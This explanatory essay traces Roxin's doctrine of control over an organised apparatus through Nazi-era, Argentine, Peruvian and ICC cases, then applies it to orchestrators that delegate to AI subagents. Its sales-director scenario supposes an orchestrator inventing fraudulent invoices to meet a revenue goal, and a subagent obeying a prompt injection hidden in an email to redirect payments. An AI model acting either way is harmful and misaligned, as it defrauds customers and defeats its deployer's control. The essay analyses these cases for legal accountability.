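# Control over an organised apparatus as a model of accountability for multi-agent AI systems

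## Leaders, executors and AI systems that delegate

Control over an organised apparatus (in German, *Organisationsherrschaft*), or the apparatus doctrine for short, is a principle of criminal law. It treats the leader of an organisation as a perpetrator of crimes that subordinates commit on the leader's orders, even though the subordinates are also guilty. The German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin proposed it in 1963, with the Nazi state in mind, arguing that such a leader controls the crime through the organisation. The International Criminal Court has since interpreted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, as including a version of it.

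Software companies now sell AI systems with an outwardly similar structure. They consist of AI agents, which are programs that are built on a language model and can use tools such as email, files or a company's billing system. One agent, the orchestrator, receives a goal from a person, splits it into parts and assigns them to other agents, the subagents. If a subagent then does something that would be a crime for a human to do, no human has carried out the act, and the person who set the goal may have typed only one sentence. Whether that person is in the same position as Roxin's leader depends partly on what criminal law means by committing a crime and partly on how the software works.

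### Committing a crime and helping with one

Most serious crimes have two parts, an act and a guilty mind. A customer who walks out of a café with someone else's coat has done the act of theft, but is not guilty of it if they honestly believed the coat was theirs. The state of mind required varies by crime. Some crimes require that the person aimed at the result, while for others it is enough that they knew it would follow or saw the risk and went ahead.

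When several people are involved in a crime, the law also distinguishes perpetrators from accessories. A perpetrator commits the crime as their own, whether alone, jointly or through someone else. An accessory contributes to a crime that someone else commits, for example by ordering, encouraging or helping. Unlike a perpetrator, an accessory can as a rule be guilty only if another person commits a crime.

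In West Germany in the 1960s, a court had to impose a life sentence on anyone it convicted as a perpetrator of murder, but it could impose as little as three years for aiding the same murder. An instigator faced the same penalty as the killer. For someone who gave the order, the choice between perpetrator and instigator therefore mostly affected whether the court declared the killing their own deed or someone else's deed that they had prompted.

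A perpetrator need not be the direct executor, the person who physically carries out the act. Suppose a doctor who wants a patient dead fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it is the evening medication. The nurse gives the injection and the patient dies. The doctor is the murderer, and the nurse, who killed without a guilty mind, is what the law calls an innocent agent. Committing a crime through another person in this way is called indirect perpetration. Its traditional justification is that the doctor decides what happens, while the nurse does not know enough to decide.

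This construction fails if the nurse reads the label on the vial, understands it and injects anyway. The nurse is then a murderer, and also decided whether the patient would die. On the traditional view, the doctor becomes only an accessory.

### Killing from a desk

The Nazi killing programmes did not fit this picture. The officials who organised them rarely held a weapon, and the people who did the killing generally knew what they were doing.

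Adolf Eichmann, the best known of these officials, ran the section of the Reich Security Main Office that organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe. Israeli agents abducted him in Argentina in May 1960. The District Court of Jerusalem convicted him on all 15 counts, and Israel hanged him on 31 May 1962, according to International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*. Eichmann claimed in his defence that he had only drawn up train timetables. The judges found that his main work had been finding the people to fill the trains, that he had wide discretion in doing it, and that his place was "amongst those who pulled the strings", according to *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, Nizkor's online copy of the ruling.

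The judges in the Eichmann case also thought that the ordinary terms of counselling and soliciting were of little use for a crime with so many participants at so many levels. In general, they wrote, "the degree of responsibility increases as we draw further away" from the man with the fatal instrument. When sentencing Eichmann (the text is also reproduced by Nizkor), they held that his responsibility for each trainload sent to Auschwitz was "not one iota less" than that of whoever pushed the victims into the gas chambers.

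The Jerusalem court could reach this result easily because the criminal code it applied treated anyone who aided or counselled a crime as having committed it. But the judges, citing English cases, accepted that merely knowing of another person's criminal plan does not make someone an accessory. They also required proof of the guilty mind. Many people died in the expulsions that Eichmann organised between 1939 and the middle of 1941, but the judges doubted that he was already aiming at extermination, so they classed those expulsions as crimes against humanity rather than the graver "crime against the Jewish People".

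West German courts distinguished perpetrators from accessories by their attitude. Under the subjective theory, which the old Imperial Court had developed in the nineteenth century, a perpetrator wants the deed as their own, while an accessory leaves it to someone else's will whether the deed happens. *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963* (Czisnik, 2021) describes how the Imperial Court applied this theory in 1940 to a woman who had drowned her sister's newborn child in a bathtub with the mother's agreement. She had done everything the crime requires herself, but the court held that she was an accessory because the interest in the child's death was the mother's.

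Courts largely applied the reasoning of the bathtub case to the Nazi regime's mass murders, accepting defendants' argument that the will behind the killings belonged to Hitler, Himmler and Heydrich. At Ulm in 1958, members of a mobile killing unit that had operated on the Lithuanian border stood trial as joint perpetrators, but the court convicted them only as accessories. Officials further from the shootings were even harder to convict. Czisnik describes the case of Georg Leibbrandt, a department head in the ministry for the occupied eastern territories, whose subordinate had given the ministry's consent to an SS plan to gas Jews instead of shooting them. A legal report prepared for the prosecution attributed that consent fully to Leibbrandt, but concluded that he could be punished only as an accessory because he had acted under orders. Two Nuremberg courts then refused to open a trial because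 they thought his knowledge of the events was unproven.

The Federal Court of Justice took the theory furthest on 19 October 1962, when it ruled on Bohdan Staschynskij, a Soviet agent. On orders from his secret service, he had killed two exiled politicians in West Germany with a poison pistol. He had acted alone and knew what the pistol was for. The court held that he was an accessory to both murders (BGHSt 18, 87 in its official reports). The Spectator (1962) called the precedent "a long step backwards in German justice" and objected that nothing in his history showed he was incapable of moral judgement. The following year, the criminal lawyer Jürgen Baumann complained that, on the courts' approach, the Nazi crimes had one perpetrator and 60 million accessories.

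Roxin attacked the same judgment. He argued that having an interest in the result is a poor test of who is a perpetrator, because instigators and helpers usually want the crime to happen too. For him, the perpetrator is the person who controls the course of events. Staschynskij is plainly a perpetrator by that measure, but his superiors are harder to classify. Legal scholars had worked out only two basic forms of indirect perpetration, deception and coercion, and neither covers a subordinate who understands the order and willingly carries it out. Roxin pointed out that with only these two forms, the head of Staschynskij's secret service, Eichmann and even Hitler would not count as perpetrators. He developed the apparatus doctrine so that they would, alongside the people who did the killing.

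### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool in May 2026 that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. Its *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* explains that Claude makes a plan from the user's prompt, divides it into subtasks, assigns them to subagents working in parallel, has the results checked and returns a single answer. An engineer, Jarred Sumner, used the tool to translate a program called Bun into another programming language. The work covered about 750,000 lines and took eleven days, with hundreds of agents writing at once and two more reviewing each file.

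Anthropic's manual for the tool, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, describes the stages in more detail. A person gives Claude a goal, such as finding every place where a website fails to check who is logged in, and Claude turns it into a short script. In the manual's example, one agent lists the relevant files, then the script starts a separate agent to audit each file and collects their findings. Depending on the settings, the person may see the planned phases and approve them, may read the script itself, or may see no approval prompt. During the run, the person can watch, pause or stop it, but cannot give new instructions until the next run. An agent may still stop to ask permission for a particular action.

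By default, up to 16 subagents work at the same time, with up to 1,000 in a run. By comparison, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* advertises up to 300 at once. Each subagent has its own context, so it works from its assigned task and whatever it reads along the way, without seeing all of the others' work. Its powers can be much wider than its task. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains that subagents inherit the connected tools and credentials of the agent that created them, so they can enter outside systems with the same access.

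When a subagent stops producing output for long enough, Anthropic's system restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt has no record of what the stalled one did, but any files already changed stay changed. If the sixth attempt also stalls, a run that has spread its work over many agents normally continues with that agent's result left blank.

At the end the system merges the results. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a feature for long lists of similar jobs. It reads a spreadsheet, starts one worker for each row from a common template, waits for the whole batch and writes the answers into a new spreadsheet, marking a row with an error if its worker never reported a result. The person who set the goal does not have to read anything else. OpenAI lets a user trace a command to the subagent that ran it, but the live feed of a session does not give a full transcript of the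 messages between agents.

The delegation chain is the sequence of instructions from the human, through one or more agents, to the agent that acts. It can be longer than two links, since OpenAI lets subagents create their own subagents if the user changes a default setting. The wording changes along the chain because the human writes the goal and the orchestrator or its script writes the tasks. Anthropic accounts for this difference in the mode where an automatic classifier checks the agents' actions for safety. It marks the prompt that a script passes to a subagent as text the script computed, and does not count it as a request from the user.

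Such a system usually also involves a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which builds or runs the system. One firm may do both.

### A sales director and forty subagents

Suppose a company sells maintenance contracts to small businesses. Its sales director uses an AI orchestrator that runs on an outside developer's model and has access to the customer list, the company mailbox and the billing system. On Monday the director gives it a goal for the quarter. The orchestrator divides the customers among 40 subagents, each of which reads its customers' files, writes to the customers and issues invoices. On Friday the orchestrator reports a single revenue figure. Some of the invoices are for repair visits that never took place, and some customers have paid them.

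In variant A, the director ordered the fraud, which was to bill two visits that nobody made to every customer who rarely checks invoices. The orchestrator divided the order into 40 tasks, and the subagents sent the invoices.

In variant B, the director asked only for more revenue, for example 15 per cent more by the end of the quarter, and mentioned neither false invoices nor any limit on methods. The orchestrator came up with invented repair visits as a way to reach the target and wrote the tasks accordingly. The director saw the revenue figure but did not open the individual invoices.

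Variant C starts with an honest goal and plan, but an outsider has sent the company an email containing a hidden instruction to any AI agent that reads it, a technique called prompt injection. One subagent reads the email while going through its customers' files, treats the instruction as part of its task, and sends out false invoices that direct payment to the outsider's bank account. The other 39 do their work properly. Developers know of this danger, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends a quarantine in which agents that read untrusted public content cannot take high-privilege actions, and other agents carry out those actions instead. The sales director's system has no such separation, so the subagent that read the email could also send invoices.

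## Roxin's argument that a leader controls the crime through an organisation

Roxin proposed replacing the courts' test with control over the crime, which is the power to decide whether and how the crime happens. Czisnik notes that the wording of the German criminal code supports Roxin. The code defines joint perpetration, instigation and aiding by what people do (carrying out an act together, bringing someone to commit it, knowingly helping) rather than by whose interest the act serves.

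Parts of Roxin's idea were older. In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a former German minister of justice, wrote that a superior who abuses a right of command for criminal ends is an indirect perpetrator. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, described the Nazi state as a pyramid of power that stood outside the law. But Radbruch did not develop the theory, and Jackson used his description to have whole organisations declared criminal. Roxin instead asked what made one person at a desk the perpetrator of a particular killing. The *Juristenzeitung*, a leading law journal, declined to print his article.

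### Three ways of controlling a crime

The simplest way to control a crime is to carry it out, for example by stabbing someone. People can also share control, as when one robber points a gun at the cashier while another empties the till, and the robbery fails if either walks away. Finally, a person can control a crime through someone else, by deceiving or coercing them.

The doctor with the poisoned syringe deceives the nurse. Other perpetrators use coercion. Suppose a man threatens to kill a shopkeeper's daughter unless the shopkeeper burns down a rival's warehouse. The shopkeeper knows what he is doing, but German law excuses someone who commits an offence to avert an immediate danger to a close relative's life when there is no other way out. The doctor exploits the nurse's ignorance, the man exploits the shopkeeper's lack of freedom, and each is liable as a perpetrator of the crime.

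A guard in a Nazi camp typically lacked neither. He knew that he was killing, and nobody was making the kind of threat that would have excused him. Roxin claimed that the leader controlled the killing all the same. His argument runs in five steps:

1. The perpetrator of a crime is whoever controls it.
2. A person can control a crime through someone else who carries it out.
3. In some organisations, a leader who orders a crime can rely on its happening, whichever member ends up carrying it out.
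4. A leader who can rely on this controls the crime, even though the member who carries it out is free and guilty.
5. The leader is therefore a perpetrator, and so is the member.

The third step separates the leader from an ordinary instigator. Someone who wants a rival dead and has no organisation must find a willing killer, persuade him and wait to see whether he does it. A leader with an apparatus gives an order and need not know who will carry it out, because the apparatus keeps working when an individual drops out. The fourth step is the controversial one because it recognises what German lawyers call a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", while the traditional view allowed only one perpetrator.

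According to Czisnik, Roxin argued at the end of the 1963 article that the right way to decide who is a perpetrator is to look at how people actually control crimes and describe the typical forms that control takes. He denied that any exact definition could settle every case by logic. His conditions therefore describe one kind of organisation, which he drew mainly from the Nazi state. To apply them to another organisation, one has to check whether it gives its leader the same control over the result.

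### The conditions

In his 1963 article, Roxin set three conditions: the executors are interchangeable, the leader has power to command them, and the organisation operates outside the legal order. He kept all three in *El dominio de organización como forma independiente de autoría mediata* (2006), a lecture he gave in Seville, and added a fourth, the executors' heightened readiness to act.

A person has the power to command, in Roxin's sense, if they have authority to give orders within a tightly run organisation and use it to bring about crimes. The authority need not extend over the whole organisation. The commandant of a Nazi camp was an indirect perpetrator of the killings he ordered, although he was following orders from Berlin. One killing can therefore have a chain of indirect perpetrators, one above another. Eichmann belonged to such a chain because he both received and gave orders.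 Roxin's reason was that a person in this position can direct their part of the organisation without leaving the crime to the decision of the people below. Camp staff who neither ordered killings nor took part in them were at most accessories, and only if they had knowingly furthered the crimes.

Interchangeability means that if one subordinate refuses, another will carry out the order. This was central to Roxin's theory in 1963 because it explained how a leader could be sure of the result without controlling any particular subordinate. Eichmann's lawyer used the same idea as a defence, arguing in Jerusalem that the crimes would have happened anyway. Roxin answered that a person who commits a crime is no less responsible because someone else would otherwise have committed it. Critics have challenged interchangeability as a condition, and by 2006 Roxin accepted that executors can be replaceable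 to different degrees. He compared the extermination camps with the Berlin Wall, where the shooting depended on a few soldiers, and concluded that it was better not to rest the theory on interchangeability alone.

Detachment from the law means that the organisation as a whole must operate outside the legal order in the field where it commits its crimes. It may keep to the law in other fields, as the East German state and even the Nazi state often did. Roxin requires this detachment, again, because the leader must be certain that the order will be carried out. If East German law had forbidden shooting at people who fled, and only some unauthorised officials had ordered it, a border guard could have refused at any time by pointing to the law. Roxin's supporters dispute this condition more than any other.

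Roxin originally overlooked one condition, the executors' heightened readiness to act. He described several pressures on members of such an organisation. They are expected to fit in, and may go along with things that would never have occurred to them on their own. Some are ambitious, fanatical, or glad of the chance to be cruel without punishment. Others dislike what they are doing but reason that somebody else would do it otherwise. A few fear for their jobs or their colleagues' respect, or assume that nobody will punish them for something that came from the top. None of this excuses the executors, and some of it increases their guilt, but it makes an order more likely to succeed.

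Other lawyers had already tried to base the theory on willingness. In 1965, Friedrich-Christian Schroeder argued that a leader is a perpetrator because he exploits a subordinate's settled resolve to follow any order. Herzberg (2009), in *Das Fujimori-Urteil*, pointed out that such people exist outside organisations too, so Schroeder's test could make a husband the perpetrator of a theft that his obedient wife commits at his request. Roxin agreed that willingness alone gives nobody control, because a person eager to obey is still free. He therefore counted it only as a feature of how the organisation works, alongside the other three conditions.

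### How can the leader be in control if the executor is responsible?

The main objection rests on the principle of responsibility. A court convicts the camp guard of murder because he decided to kill, understood what he was doing and could have refused. But if control over the crime is the power to decide whether it happens, and the guard had that power, then the leader who sent the order did not. To convict both as perpetrators, a court would have to treat the same decision as the guard's own when it judges the guard and as the leader's when it judges the leader. On this view, indirect perpetration requires an executor who is not fully responsible, so a leader who orders a free person to kill must be something other than an indirect perpetrator.

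Yıldız (2025) argues that controlling another person's will requires finding and exploiting a defect in it, such as ignorance or fear. A willing member of an organisation has no such defect, so Yıldız concludes that the apparatus doctrine is a practical solution without a sufficient philosophical foundation.

Herzberg reached a similar conclusion from undisputed cases. A terrorist leaves a time bomb in a parked car. A father tells his twelve-year-old son to take 100 euros from his grandmother's room in a care home. If the bomb kills someone or the boy takes the money, the terrorist and the father are perpetrators, even though neither could be sure that the plan would work. Herzberg argued that they are perpetrators because no responsible person stands between them and the result. In a chain of command there is always such a person, and he thought Roxin emphasised the certainty of the result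 to make up for this difference.

Herzberg also denied that the result was certain. The Nazi leadership had resolved to kill every Jew in Poland, yet about one in ten survived. Officials ordered to round people up sometimes only pretended to comply and warned individuals in time. On the railway ramp at Auschwitz, the camp doctor Josef Mengele decided almost as he pleased who went straight to the gas chambers and who would work. Nobody could have stopped the whole killing programme by refusing, but a murder charge concerns the death of a particular person, and whether that person died could depend a good deal on which official they met.

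These facts count against any claim that an apparatus guarantees each death, but less against the weaker claim that a leader can usually expect an order to succeed. How much certainty the doctrine needs is therefore unclear, and Roxin sometimes writes of a "guarantee" and sometimes of a high probability.

### Joint perpetrator or instigator

Lawyers who accept the objection still want to convict the leader. Some of them, including Günther Jakobs, Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Thomas Weigend, call the leader a joint perpetrator. In a passage that Herzberg quotes, Jescheck and Weigend argue that the leader is a joint perpetrator precisely because he dominates the organisation, and that the shared resolve comes from everyone's awareness that certain acts are to follow the leadership's instructions. Harro Otto adds that the subordinate adopts the criminal plan by acting on it.

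Roxin replied that giving an order and obeying it is not a joint decision. The official at a desk takes no part in the killing itself and usually does not even know the person who does it. Their contributions do not interlock like those of the two robbers, and they do not work on the same level. Herzberg, who rejected Roxin's theory, agreed with him on this point. If joint perpetration required only that one person plans a crime and another knowingly goes along, a man who persuades his wife to steal from a supermarket would be a joint perpetrator, and hardly any cases of instigation would be left.

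Herzberg himself classed the leader as an instigator. German and Peruvian law both punish a person who intentionally brings another to commit a crime, and he thought a president who orders a murder undeniably does this. He saw no need to also treat the president as an indirect perpetrator, since both codes set the same penalty for instigators as for perpetrators.

Kai Ambos defended the apparatus doctrine by arguing that an instigator must have an identifiable executor and an identifiable crime in view, while a leader who starts a killing programme may know neither. Herzberg answered that a perpetrator must also intend the crime, so the same limits apply to instigators and perpetrators. In Hitler's purge of June 1934, for example, the killers mistook the music critic Wilhelm Schmidt for a leader of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, and murdered him. Hitler did not intend that death,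 so it lay outside the limits under either label.

Roxin himself made the other argument, which is about who decides that the crime will happen. An instigator stays outside the events and leaves someone else to decide whether and how to commit the crime. In an apparatus, the leader decides that it will happen, and the executor is mostly at the scene by chance. The executor's refusal will not usually save the victim. Roxin thought that calling the leader an "instigator" reverses the actual distribution of power.

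If the penalty is the same, the dispute is partly about what to call a mass murderer. Herzberg gave the choice of label no weight, because one can make almost any label sound fitting. *Indirect Perpetration Theory* (2015), a defence of the doctrine, argues that the label matters for international crimes. It reasons that criminal law is unlikely to deter heads of state and so serves largely to condemn and punish them, which means the label should express what the leader did.

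If the executors are AI subagents, whether the sales director is classed as an instigator or a perpetrator could determine whether there is a conviction at all. A person can be an instigator only if someone else commits a crime, and no court today would convict a subagent of fraud. The principle of responsibility would not prevent a court from calling the director a perpetrator, because it protects the idea that a responsible person's decision is their own. On Herzberg's analysis, the subagents would be closer to the bomb and the child than to the camp guard, provided that no responsible person stood between the director and the invoices.

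### Control over the apparatus

Roxin called the objection from responsibility a seductive idea that rests on three mistakes. One is to treat the individual guard as the leader's instrument. For Roxin, the instrument is the organisation, with its many members, fixed procedures and supply of people ready to carry out orders. Because the leader controls the organisation, he need not control the guard's will, and the guard can remain as free as the principle of responsibility requires.

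Roxin also rejected the critics' assumption that only one person can control a crime. He thought that the guard and the leader could both control it, because they control different things. The guard controls the action, because he performs it, and the leader controls the organisation, which ensures the result without his performing anything.

Finally, Roxin argued that the critics are wrong to infer control from a defect in the executor, as with the deceived nurse or the threatened shopkeeper. He thought they should establish it directly, from the position that the person behind the crime occupies in the whole course of events. By that measure, the leader of an apparatus has more control than someone who deceives or threatens a single person. The doctor's plan fails if the nurse notices that the syringe looks wrong, whereas an apparatus would replace the nurse with another executor.

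This answers the charge of contradiction, because a leader's control over an organisation does not compete with a guard's control over his own hands. But the answer depends on the empirical claim that the organisation will deliver the result, and Herzberg's examples concern that claim. Roxin responded that indirect perpetration can always fail. When someone uses a mentally ill or threatened executor, the plan may also go wrong, and nobody concludes that this person was never an indirect perpetrator.

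Herzberg's rejoinder seems right as far as it goes. When someone uses a deceived or threatened executor, the executor's lack of responsibility makes the person behind them a perpetrator, whether or not the plan works. In an apparatus, the leader's status as a perpetrator has to rest on the reliability of the result instead. Failures are therefore evidence about whether the leader had control. A few would not disprove it, but an organisation that often failed to carry out its leader's orders would not fit Roxin's theory.

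Yıldız accepts that someone who commands a strict hierarchy does a more serious wrong than an ordinary instigator, but he proposes to explain this by the leader's legal relationship with the victim. If that relationship gives the leader special duties and the orders breach them, the leader directly invades the victim's rights and is therefore an indirect perpetrator. A president who has citizens killed would be an obvious example. Leaders without such duties would fall outside the doctrine however reliable their organisations were, which makes his version narrower than Roxin's in one respect.

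### What national courts made of the doctrine

Argentina's courts were the first to use the doctrine, in the trial of the military juntas that ruled the country from 1976 to 1983. According to *The Judgment Against Fujimori for Human Rights Violations*, an English edition of a later Peruvian ruling, the federal appeal court in Buenos Aires convicted senior commanders as indirect perpetrators on 9 December 1985. It reasoned that they had at all times kept control over the people who carried out the crimes. Roxin located control in the apparatus, not in power over individuals, so the court's wording is closer to the view his critics attack than to his own.

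Accounts conflict on the Argentine Supreme Court's review of 30 December 1986. According to the Peruvian judges, the court was divided, but its majority also applied the doctrine. In other accounts, it disagreed with the appeal court about how to classify the commanders. The Argentine case is therefore better evidence that judges found the doctrine usable than that the Supreme Court adopted it.

In Germany the turning point came on 26 July 1994, when the Federal Court of Justice ruled on three members of East Germany's National Defence Council. Border guards had shot people trying to flee to the West, and others had died on landmines. The lower court had treated the three men as instigators, but the Federal Court declared them indirect perpetrators of the killings, even though German courts had also convicted guards of intentional homicide for the shootings. In 1962 the same court had held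 that Staschynskij, who fired the poison himself, was only an accessory.

The Federal Court's test resembles Roxin's. It asked whether the leader uses conditions that the organisation has created, so that an order sets off a regular course of events, and whether he exploits the executor's "unconditional readiness" to commit the crime. Like Roxin, it compared the leader with other indirect perpetrators, observing that someone who works through a mistaken or incapable person often has far less control over the result. But it did not confine the doctrine to organisations outside the law. It suggested that the same approach could determine responsibility in business enterprises, an extension Roxin rejected, and it has since applied the theory to officials, organised crime and white-collar crime, as Kretschmer (2020) notes.

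The fullest judicial treatment of Roxin's argument came in the trial of Alberto Fujimori, who was president of Peru in the 1990s, during a war with the Maoist guerrilla movement Shining Path. WOLA (2009), a human rights organisation in Washington, lists the crimes in the trial. In 1991 gunmen killed 15 people and gravely wounded four at Barrios Altos, a district of Lima. In 1992 nine students and a professor from La Cantuta university were abducted and later killed. The trial also covered the kidnapping of a journalist and a businessman after Fujimori closed congress in April 1992. An army intelligence unit, the Colina detachment, had carried out the murders. On 7 April 2009 a special chamber of Peru's Supreme Court unanimously convicted Fujimori as an indirect perpetrator and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

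The Peruvian judges first required that the organisation have a strict hierarchy that assigns roles from above, and that it operate independently of particular members. Because such an organisation works automatically, the person at the top can be confident that an order will take effect without knowing who will carry it out. The judges then required Roxin's four conditions: the power to command, detachment from the law, interchangeable executors and their heightened readiness to act.

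The judges developed the concept of the power to command further than Roxin had. A leader at the top controls the whole organisation, while a mid-level officer controls only the sector where he may give orders, and both can be indirect perpetrators. The prosecution does not need to find a written order. The judges distinguished formal commands, like those of the Argentine juntas, from signals that insiders understand. For example, before an assassination, Shining Path's leadership had the victim "unmasked", or denounced on posters, in leaflets or at a party meeting, and members knew that a killing would follow. Peruvian courts had already convicted the movement's leader, Abimael Guzmán, as an indirect perpetrator of its killings, so they applied the same doctrine to the head of state and to the leader of the organisation fighting the state.

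Like Roxin, the Peruvian judges assessed detachment from the law against international as well as domestic law, so a state that violates human rights acts outside the legal order even if its rulers have declared the acts lawful. They found that the killings at Barrios Altos and La Cantuta were part of a policy of eliminating suspected subversives, which the head of state had ordered or approved and military intelligence had carried out.

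Herzberg complained that the 708-page Fujimori judgment repeats Roxin's theory at length without criticism or new arguments. He also doubted that the Colina detachment was the kind of apparatus Roxin had in mind. It had a little over 30 members and killed 25 people in two operations, and he could find no principled point at which a group becomes large enough or lawless enough for the doctrine to apply. He thought that if Fujimori had picked the men himself and named the victims to them, the case would have been ordinary instigation. Herzberg would have convicted Fujimori of instigating the murders, but conceded that this would have made no practical difference.

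## How the International Criminal Court reads Article 25(3)(a)

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, not for commercial fraud. Its judges have worked with the apparatus doctrine since 2008, mostly in cases about armed groups much more loosely organised than the Nazi state. Several judges have explained in writing why they think the Court should not have adopted the doctrine.

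### From the text to the theory

Article 25(3) of the Court's Statute lists the ways a person can be responsible for a crime. Sub-paragraph (a) covers anyone who commits the crime alone, jointly with someone else or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". It does not mention organisations or control. Sub-paragraph (b) covers ordering, soliciting and inducing, (c) covers aiding, and (d) covers any other contribution to a crime by a group with a common purpose.

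The ICC's *Judgment pursuant to article 74 of the Statute* (2014), in the case of the Congolese militia president Germain Katanga, gives the fullest account of how judges came to interpret Article 25(3)(a) using Roxin's control theory. The trial judges started from the distinction between committing a crime, in (a), and contributing to someone else's crime, in (b) to (d). To apply that distinction they needed a test of who commits a crime, which the article does not supply.

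The judges identify perpetrators under sub-paragraph (a) by their control over the crime, which is also Roxin's test. They rejected a test of whether the person physically carried out part of the crime, because sub-paragraph (a) includes people who act through others. They also rejected a test based on intention, which earlier international tribunals had used. Article 30 of the Statute sets the same default state of mind for perpetrators and instigators, so intention cannot distinguish them.

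The closing words of sub-paragraph (a), which allow a person to commit a crime through someone who is criminally responsible, led the judges to the apparatus doctrine. They reasoned that there must be some way of controlling what a responsible person does. Deception and coercion seldom provide that control, but control over an organisation can. The judges also expected most of their cases to involve many people acting within one structure.

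They did not make Roxin's theory a requirement. They considered only control over the crime indispensable, and a person might also gain that control in other ways. They also noted that some members of an organisation may bear no criminal responsibility for what they do in it. The ICC's version of the doctrine therefore does not depend on guilty subordinates, but each executor must still be "another person", and whether an AI subagent can be one is a separate problem.

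### The elements

Pre-trial judges first used the control test in 2007, when they sent Thomas Lubanga, the leader of a Congolese armed group, to trial. On 30 September 2008 they extended it to organisations. The suspects this time were Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, whom the prosecutor accused of leading two militias that attacked the village of Bogoro on 24 February 2003. The judges set three requirements, which later pre-trial chambers repeated and which a judge at the subsequent trial, Van den Wyngaert (2012), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert*, summarised:

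- the suspect has control over the organisation;
- the organisation is an organised and hierarchical apparatus of power;
- almost automatic compliance with the suspect's orders secures the execution of the crimes.

Compliance could come from a supply of replacements or, the pre-trial judges added, from harsh training.

In 2014 the trial judges in Katanga reduced these elements to two criteria. The organisation must work automatically, which they called "functional automatism" and explained mainly by the fact that its members are interchangeable. Personal ties between the leader and the person who carries out the crime make no difference, and the organisation must be able to outlast changes in its membership. Following Roxin, the judges excluded half a dozen criminals who form a group and choose a leader, because such a group consists only of its members' relationships with each other. But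 they did not require a bureaucracy like Nazi Germany's, since modern criminal groups take many forms.

The leader must also exercise control over at least part of the apparatus, deliberately directing it towards the crime so that no subordinate is free to choose whether the crime happens. A brigade commander can meet this criterion for their own brigade, but a figurehead of any rank cannot. The leader must also know the facts that give them control, such as their own position and how the organisation works.

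Roxin did not make clear whether the leader needs a guarantee or only a high probability that subordinates will carry out an order. The trial judges wrote of "near-automatic obedience" and of replacements who are "usually" available, which suggests that a high probability is enough. They also left out two of Roxin's conditions, detachment from the law and the executors' heightened readiness to act, so on the face of the judgment an organisation with lawful purposes could qualify.

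### A militia that failed the test

Katanga's militia, drawn from the Ngiti ethnic group, had many features of an organised apparatus. It had thousands of fighters in several camps, and each camp had at least one commander. It trained some of its fighters, held parades and supplied weapons and ammunition centrally from Aveba, the town where Katanga lived. The judges accepted that he led the militia. He was its president, was responsible for security and public order in the area, and received, stored and distributed its weapons.

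The evidence did not show that Katanga could give the camp commanders orders and have them carried out, or that he could discipline them. The judges also could not determine how much authority the commanders had over their own men. Without a central and effective chain of command, the judges held, the evidence did not prove that the militia was an apparatus of power in February 2003 or that Katanga controlled the crimes at Bogoro. The same trial chamber had acquitted Ngudjolo in December 2012, after finding no credible evidence that he had issued military orders, taken steps to enforce them or punished anyone.

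A majority of the judges convicted Katanga under sub-paragraph (d), on contributions to a group's crime, instead of (a). They had warned the parties in November 2012, six months after the closing statements, that they might do so. The defence objected that it needed to investigate the new case but that fighting in eastern Congo prevented it. It listed 43 possible witnesses whom it had been unable to meet and asked the judges to end the proceedings permanently. In March 2014 the majority refused and convicted Katanga as an accessory to murder, an attack on civilians, pillaging and the destruction of property. His contribution was largely to help arm the militia, knowing what it intended to do. He received 12 years in prison.

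The dispute over the late change shows that the choice of sub-paragraph matters, even though the Statute fixes no separate penalty for each. A defendant accused of controlling an organisation can defend himself by showing that nobody obeyed him, but that defence does not help someone accused of supplying weapons.

### Several leaders with one plan

The prosecution alleged that two militias had attacked Bogoro together. But each leader could command only his own fighters, and it was not always possible to tell which militia a killer belonged to, so neither joint nor indirect perpetration alone would make both leaders perpetrators of every killing. In 2008 the pre-trial judges therefore combined the two forms. If two leaders act jointly, and one of them controls the person who carries out the crime, the other is also responsible for it. Lawyers call this indirect co-perpetration.

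To hold leaders responsible for jointly committing a crime through other people, the Court requires a common plan. The plan need not be aimed at a crime, but carrying it out must be virtually certain to lead to one. Each leader must also make an essential contribution, meaning that without it the crime would not have happened or would have happened in a significantly different way. The leaders must also control the people who carry out the crime.

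Bosco Ntaganda is the clearest example of a conviction on this basis. He was deputy chief of staff of the FPLC, the army of the UPC, the movement Lubanga led. In July 2019 a trial chamber found that he, Lubanga and the chief of staff, Floribert Kisembo, had agreed to drive all members of the Lendu ethnic group out of the places they attacked in 2002 and 2003. The chamber required that the executors' own will had become "irrelevant", so that the leaders were responsible for the executors' acts as if the leaders had committed them themselves.

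The appeal judgment, ICC (2021), recounts the evidence of organisation that was missing in Katanga's case. The FPLC was a well-functioning armed force with a disciplinary system that made soldiers carry out orders. Recruits learned that the Lendu were the enemy. Commanders used a phrase, *kupiga na kuchaji*, that soldiers understood as an order to attack all Lendu, including civilians, and loot their property. Soldiers who killed Lendu went unpunished, but those who kept the best loot instead of giving it to their commanders risked punishment. The trial judges also found that when one commander would not set out for an assault, Ntaganda reacted strongly and answered that commanders had to obey their superiors and always had. The ICC's *Ntaganda case* (2021) reports that in March 2021 the Appeals Chamber confirmed his conviction on 18 counts by a majority and his 30-year sentence unanimously.

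Ntaganda's conviction included murders and looting by ethnic Hema civilians who followed the soldiers into the town of Mongbwalu. The trial judges held that the soldiers controlled these civilians and that the leaders controlled the soldiers. In *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda's appeal*, Morrison (2021), one of the appeal judges, pointed out that a witness had called the civilians badly organised and could hardly tell who led them. A few days after taking the town, the FPLC had ordered an end to the looting and killing, but both had continued. If a leader's control rests on automatic compliance, the fact that people ignored this order is evidence against such control.

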